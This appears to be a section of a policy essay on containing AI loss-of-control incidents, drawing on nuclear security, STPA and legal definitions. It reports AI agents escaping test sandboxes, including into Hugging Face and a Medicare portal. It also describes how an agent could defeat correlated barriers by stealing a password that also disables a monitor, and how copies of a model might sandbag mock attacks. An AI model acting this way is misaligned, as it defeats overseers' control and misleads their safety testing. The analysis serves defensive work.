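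Gruetzemacher proposes that each class of containment should begin once the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage the containment would cause. This keeps the response proportionate, but it bases the decision on damage already done rather than the damage that delay would allow. Suppose an incident has cost $80 million so far, the cost is doubling every day, and a network shutdown would cost $10 billion. Officials who followed the rule would wait a week before shutting down the network. If the copies of the AI system were doubling at the same rate, there would be 128 times as many by then, perhaps too many to remove.

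A better rule would compare the cost of acting with the harm that acting could still prevent. If $p$ is the chance that an incident gets out of reach, $L$ is the loss if it does, and $K$ is the cost of a response that would stop it, the response is worth making when

$$pL > K.$$

Pausing a test run at a cost of $10,000 to avoid a possible loss of $1 billion is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above one in 100,000. A $10 billion shutdown to avoid a $100 billion loss is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. Officials would have to guess the probability $p$ and the loss $L$, often badly. But the rule still explains why a pause should need very little evidence and a national shutdown a great deal.

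Grades can therefore satisfy people who want a separate name for the gravest events. They don't settle whether recoverable losses should count at all, since Stix and colleagues leave their lowest degree out of "loss of control" just as Gruetzemacher leaves out sub-LOC. They also don't remove the need to judge an event early. A duty officer can usually pick a nuclear code word on the first day, because it depends mainly on what has happened to the weapon, but what it takes to regain control may be among the last things anyone learns about an AI incident.

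Officials could assign a provisional grade and revise it as they learned more, but someone would have to report the incident before anyone knew whether it was reversible.

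## What changes when the thing that escapes can act

Whether people can regain control depends partly on what the escaped thing does when they try. A lost warhead does nothing by itself, a pathogen multiplies and evolves without aims, and an AI agent can read an error message and try a different approach.

*Agency* here means the ability to choose actions in response to a barrier. It comes in degrees and implies nothing about consciousness. A chess program has it only on a chessboard, where it adjusts to its opponent's moves.

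Agency changes how well a good safety record predicts future safety. A warhead can't search for a way out, though people may look for a way to get at it. In pathogens, mutation and natural selection amount to a blind search in which most of the failures die. An AI agent can search deliberately and keep a list of what has failed.

### When something looks for the weak point

The US limit of a one-in-a-million chance of accidental nuclear detonation applies to events such as crashes and lightning strikes. According to the Department of Defense, the chance that a natural source accidentally operates one of a bomb's strong links is far below that. Unlike lightning, an agent could notice that one signal pattern had failed and try another.

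If an electronic lock has a million equally likely codes, a random electrical pulse that happens to form a code has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. A program that tries 1,000 different codes a second will open it within 17 minutes. If the lock shuts down permanently after five wrong codes, the program's chance falls to five in a million. Strong links and permissive action links have limits of this kind.

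A thief doesn't have to guess the code, though. He can steal it or persuade an officer to enter it, and nobody has a complete list of such methods. This is why security planners have trouble with *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts estimate the chance of each chain of failures and combine the results. Congress wanted advice on whether the Department of Energy should use the method to protect nuclear weapons sites. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against it, because there was no comprehensive basis for working out which strategies attackers might use or how likely each was to succeed. The report still favored structured analysis, and recommended that staff invent a wide range of attacks and track what an attacker could find out about each site.

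An AI agent is more like a thief than lightning, because it can look for a way past a barrier. A sandbox that has held through 10,000 ordinary tasks has mostly contained agents with no reason to leave. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had got stuck on tasks they couldn't solve inside the test.

### Two barriers

Designers can get very small risks on paper by multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers. Suppose a sandbox fails to hold an agent in 1% of its attempts to get out, and a monitoring program fails to stop 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one attempt in 10,000. More generally, if each barrier fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, the chance that both fail is

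$$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

| Correlation between failures | Both barriers fail in one attempt | At least one escape in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 95% |
| 1 (they always fail together) | 1% | More than 99.9% |

A correlation of 0.3 between the failures of the two barriers makes an escape on any one attempt about 31 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. If the barriers always fail together, the second adds no protection.

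Accidents can cause linked failures, as when the breakup of the bomber over Goldsboro disabled two safety mechanisms, but an agent can cause them deliberately. If it finds several ways out of a sandbox, it can pick one that also disables the monitor, for instance by stealing an administrator's password that works on both. Engineers who had measured $\rho$ from ordinary breakdowns would then underestimate it. The National Research Council committee saw a similar problem at nuclear weapons sites and listed the dependencies among security measures as one of three key shortcomings.

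The last column treats every attempt as independent. An agent that learns from its failures could need fewer attempts. But if the barriers have no flaw it can exploit, even a million attempts will fail. Removing a route, for example by unplugging a network cable, can therefore help more than adding another monitor to it.

### How nuclear security deals with people

Stix and colleagues argue that an AI system could itself cause a loss of control, and that other safety-critical sectors have not meaningfully accounted for this. But they searched for the phrase "loss of control", and nuclear security has long had safeguards, under other names, against people who might cause a loss on purpose.

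The *two-person rule* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. The rule depends on two people being unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. It is weaker against a conspiracy or a mistake that both people make.

*Personnel reliability programmes* decide who may be one of the two. The Departments of Defense and Energy each run one. Before certifying somebody, officials conduct a security investigation and a medical evaluation, review the person's file, verify their qualifications and interview them. They repeat the evaluation periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. This relies on a person's past being a fair guide to their future conduct. The threat of losing their careers or going to prison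 probably also deters most people.

*Force-on-force tests* use mock attackers. The Department of Defense runs them for nuclear weapons, but more is public about the civilian version. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how it works. Inspectors first study a site's defences and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then design an attack to exploit the weaknesses they found, with help from active-duty special operations troops. At a power plant, the mock attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At sites with weapons-usable material, they may also try to steal it.

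In 2025, the commission ran 33 of these exercises, and the defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that by 1998, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. The one-in-a-million limit on bombs covers different sites and dangers, but the gap between that limit and these failure rates suggests how much harder it is to stop an opponent who picks the route.

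The tests rely on mock attackers being as capable as real ones and trying to win. The commission plans to stop running the exercises itself after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead observe a single exercise that each plant conducts. It says the new approach focuses more on plants finding their own deficiencies. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, fears that the mock attacks will become less realistic, because plants will have too many opportunities to tilt the test in favour of their own guards. By his account, about 5–10% of plants still fail each year, so independent testers still have weaknesses to find.

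Stix and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong. Their own list of definitions includes enemies gaining control of a nuclear weapon. They could reply that the weapon is inert in all these cases, whereas an AI agent is both the thing under guard and the possible intruder. That differs from guarding a bomb, but nuclear commanders also have to control people. An officer with a launch code can disobey, and preventing that is part of negative control. But other sectors have not had to deal with an insider that exists in thousands of copies.

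### Which assumptions fail for many copies of one model

The two-person rule loses most of its value if copies of the same model fill both roles. A second, independent officer can cut a one-in-1,000 risk of misuse to one in a million. But if a model has a flaw that shows up in a particular situation, a second copy probably has it too, and the risk stays close to one in 1,000. In Anthropic's most serious incident, none of the four runs ended because the model recognized a real target.

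Copies of a model can behave differently because their outputs vary and developers can give them different instructions. A copy told only to look for misconduct may catch it in another copy. A different company's model would be a better second check, though the two models may share some weaknesses if they learned from similar data.

The assumption of few colluders also fails. Civilian nuclear sites must defend against a *design-basis threat*, a set of assumptions about the attackers and their equipment and tactics. Regulators increased the assumed size of the attacking force after 11 September 2001, according to Lyman. Recruiting even a dozen people for an armed attack on a power plant is hard, but a developer can start another thousand copies of an agent in minutes. AI developers could also write a design-basis threat, but they would have to base the number of attackers on the available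 computing power.

Personnel vetting partly carries over to AI models. A new model has no career for investigators to check, and it may behave better during a test than afterwards if it can recognize the test. But developers can put the same model through thousands of situations and read its written reasoning, which no personnel officer can do with a recruit. If they find a fault, they know to look for it in every copy.

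Legal deterrence doesn't work directly on a model, because nobody can send it to prison, but the law can still deter the company that runs it. Gruetzemacher suggests that strong defences might deter a sufficiently capable AI system by making it less confident that a takeover would succeed. He also thinks a system might take large risks if it expects its developer to replace it soon. Both ideas are speculative.

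The assumption most clearly out of date is that intruders move at human speed. Guards at a weapons site have time to respond because an intruder must cut fences and break through doors. An AI agent with a stolen password may need only seconds, so people can't be the first line of response. Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit breakers would be quicker, and he wants them to disconnect the system by default if anyone or anything tampers with them.

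Mock attacks carry over best to AI, because a developer can use copies of its own model as attackers that never tire. But if the copies deliberately underperform, the defenses will look stronger than they are.

The nuclear exercises also have two precautions that AI developers could copy. The mock attackers' weapons and explosives are simulated, and a separate security force guards the site throughout. Several of the AI agents that got out in 2026 were taking hacking tests, which are also a kind of mock attack, but they had real tools and a working route to the internet, and OpenAI had left its monitors off.

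### Finding causes without intent

A different approach is to ask how control can fail, whether or not anything is trying to defeat it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* does this for AI using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that builds on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. STPA treats a system as a set of loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it.

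Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, draw the loops, and look for four kinds of *unsafe control action*:

- nobody gives a command when the process needs one;
- somebody gives a command that creates a danger;
- a command comes at the wrong time;
- a command lasts for too long or stops too soon.

They then ask what could cause each one. Often the controller has a mistaken picture of the process, as at Minot, at the CDC in 2014 and in Anthropic's tests, and nobody in these cases wanted the safeguard to fail.

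The method can also identify dangers in a system whose parts all work as intended. An operator may see that an AI system needs to be switched off but leave it running because the business depends on it. Managers may relax a precaution after a quiet period that was only luck. Somebody may give a weak AI system a job beyond its abilities. The study lists these as possible routes to loss of control.

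An analyst can treat agency as one of many causes of losing control. An AI system with its own goal might follow commands only when they suit that goal. It might also manipulate the system that authenticates commands, so that a real operator appears to be an impostor.

The study tests the method on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. It deals only with a human controller supervising an AI system already in use. It does not cover cooperation between agents in different systems or AI systems that modify themselves, and it leaves open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. No such analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards, a problem the National Research Council committee also had with attackers.

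### Whether adversarial cases need their own category

Gruetzemacher thinks they do, because an adversary adapts to the response. If automated systems are only reacting to one another too quickly, disconnecting them stops the problem, and people can reconnect them fairly soon. If an AI system is working against people, a quick restart gives it another chance. He also expects little political opposition to circuit breakers, because they resemble existing safeguards, whereas preparing to shut down national infrastructure would need approval at the level of national security.

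His argument about how to respond is convincing, but responders may not know which kind of incident they face. He acknowledges that the categories can overlap. In one of his accidental scenarios, many AI systems together behave like an adversary, although none of them intends to. The US nuclear rule of presuming that every incident is hostile would be a sensible answer. For AI, this would mean restarting slowly after any unexplained escape. The delay would waste some computing time, but restarting a hostile system would do much more harm.

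STPA is better for finding weaknesses before an incident, when nobody yet knows what will exploit them. The two approaches are compatible, and under either one people can report a breach without first establishing intent.

### Who is responsible

Some people will object that calling an AI system an agent excuses its developer, because "the model escaped" sounds as though nobody failed to contain it. Leveson's work supports this worry. She warns that accident investigators tend to concentrate on the triggering event when they should look at how the organization let its controls decay. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that AI systems are not human actors, but it borrows from criminology and divides the risk into misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. These terms can easily make the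 model sound responsible, rather than its developer.

Agency in the limited sense used here has no bearing on blame. A dog that has learned to open a gate has some agency, and this gives its owner more reason to fit a better latch. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the developer is the entity that sets the goals, and the agent is part of the system the developer uses to reach them. On their account, people can lose control without an AI gaining any, so a regulator could hold a company responsible without showing that its model had taken control of anything.

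This seems right as long as the company's duties depend on what its agent did, but the objection becomes much stronger if those duties depend on what the agent wanted.

### What a regulator would have to prove

A legal definition can refer to the barrier that the system passed, the ability that people lost, the system's behaviour or its motive. Each requires different evidence:

| Basis of the definition | Example | What a regulator must prove | What it can miss |
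|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | US rules on pathogen releases | Where the barrier was, and that something got past it | Misconduct where nobody had set a barrier |
| Ability | EU Code of Practice | That people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | A breach by a system that people could easily have stopped, if "reliably" is read loosely |
| Behaviour | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | What the instructions, rules or intended goals were, and that the system departed from them | Harm from a system that did as it was told |
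| Motive | A law based on Huang and colleagues' three factors | An unintended goal, the capability to cause harm, and evasion of monitoring | Breaches with no such goal behind them |

Huang and colleagues designed their framework to predict which models are risky, not to serve as a legal test. They score a model on each of the three factors and multiply the scores, and the results correlated with how often models failed in simulated scenarios. But because the scores are multiplied, a model with no misaligned motive scores zero, however badly its sandbox is set up. A law with the same structure would exclude most operational failures. It would also be hard to enforce when a model had evaded monitoring, because the regulator would have less evidence of what the model did.

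A test based only on barriers is the easiest to apply, because investigators can often tell from computer logs whether an agent crossed one. But when an agent faces no barriers, as in the AI Security Institute's runs, nothing it does counts as a breach under this test.

The law could close this gap by requiring developers to record, before each run, which systems an agent may access and what it may do there. Any action outside those limits would count as a breach. The US pathogen rules similarly treat a sealed tube as released if it has left the registered room. A regulator would need the power to reject limits so broad that no agent could exceed them.

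This test considers behaviour only if it appears in the logs. Responders would still want to know whether the agent adapts, so a reporting form could include a question about whether it changed its approach after something blocked it. For the agent that got into the Medicare portal, whoever filled in the form could answer yes without working out what the agent wanted.
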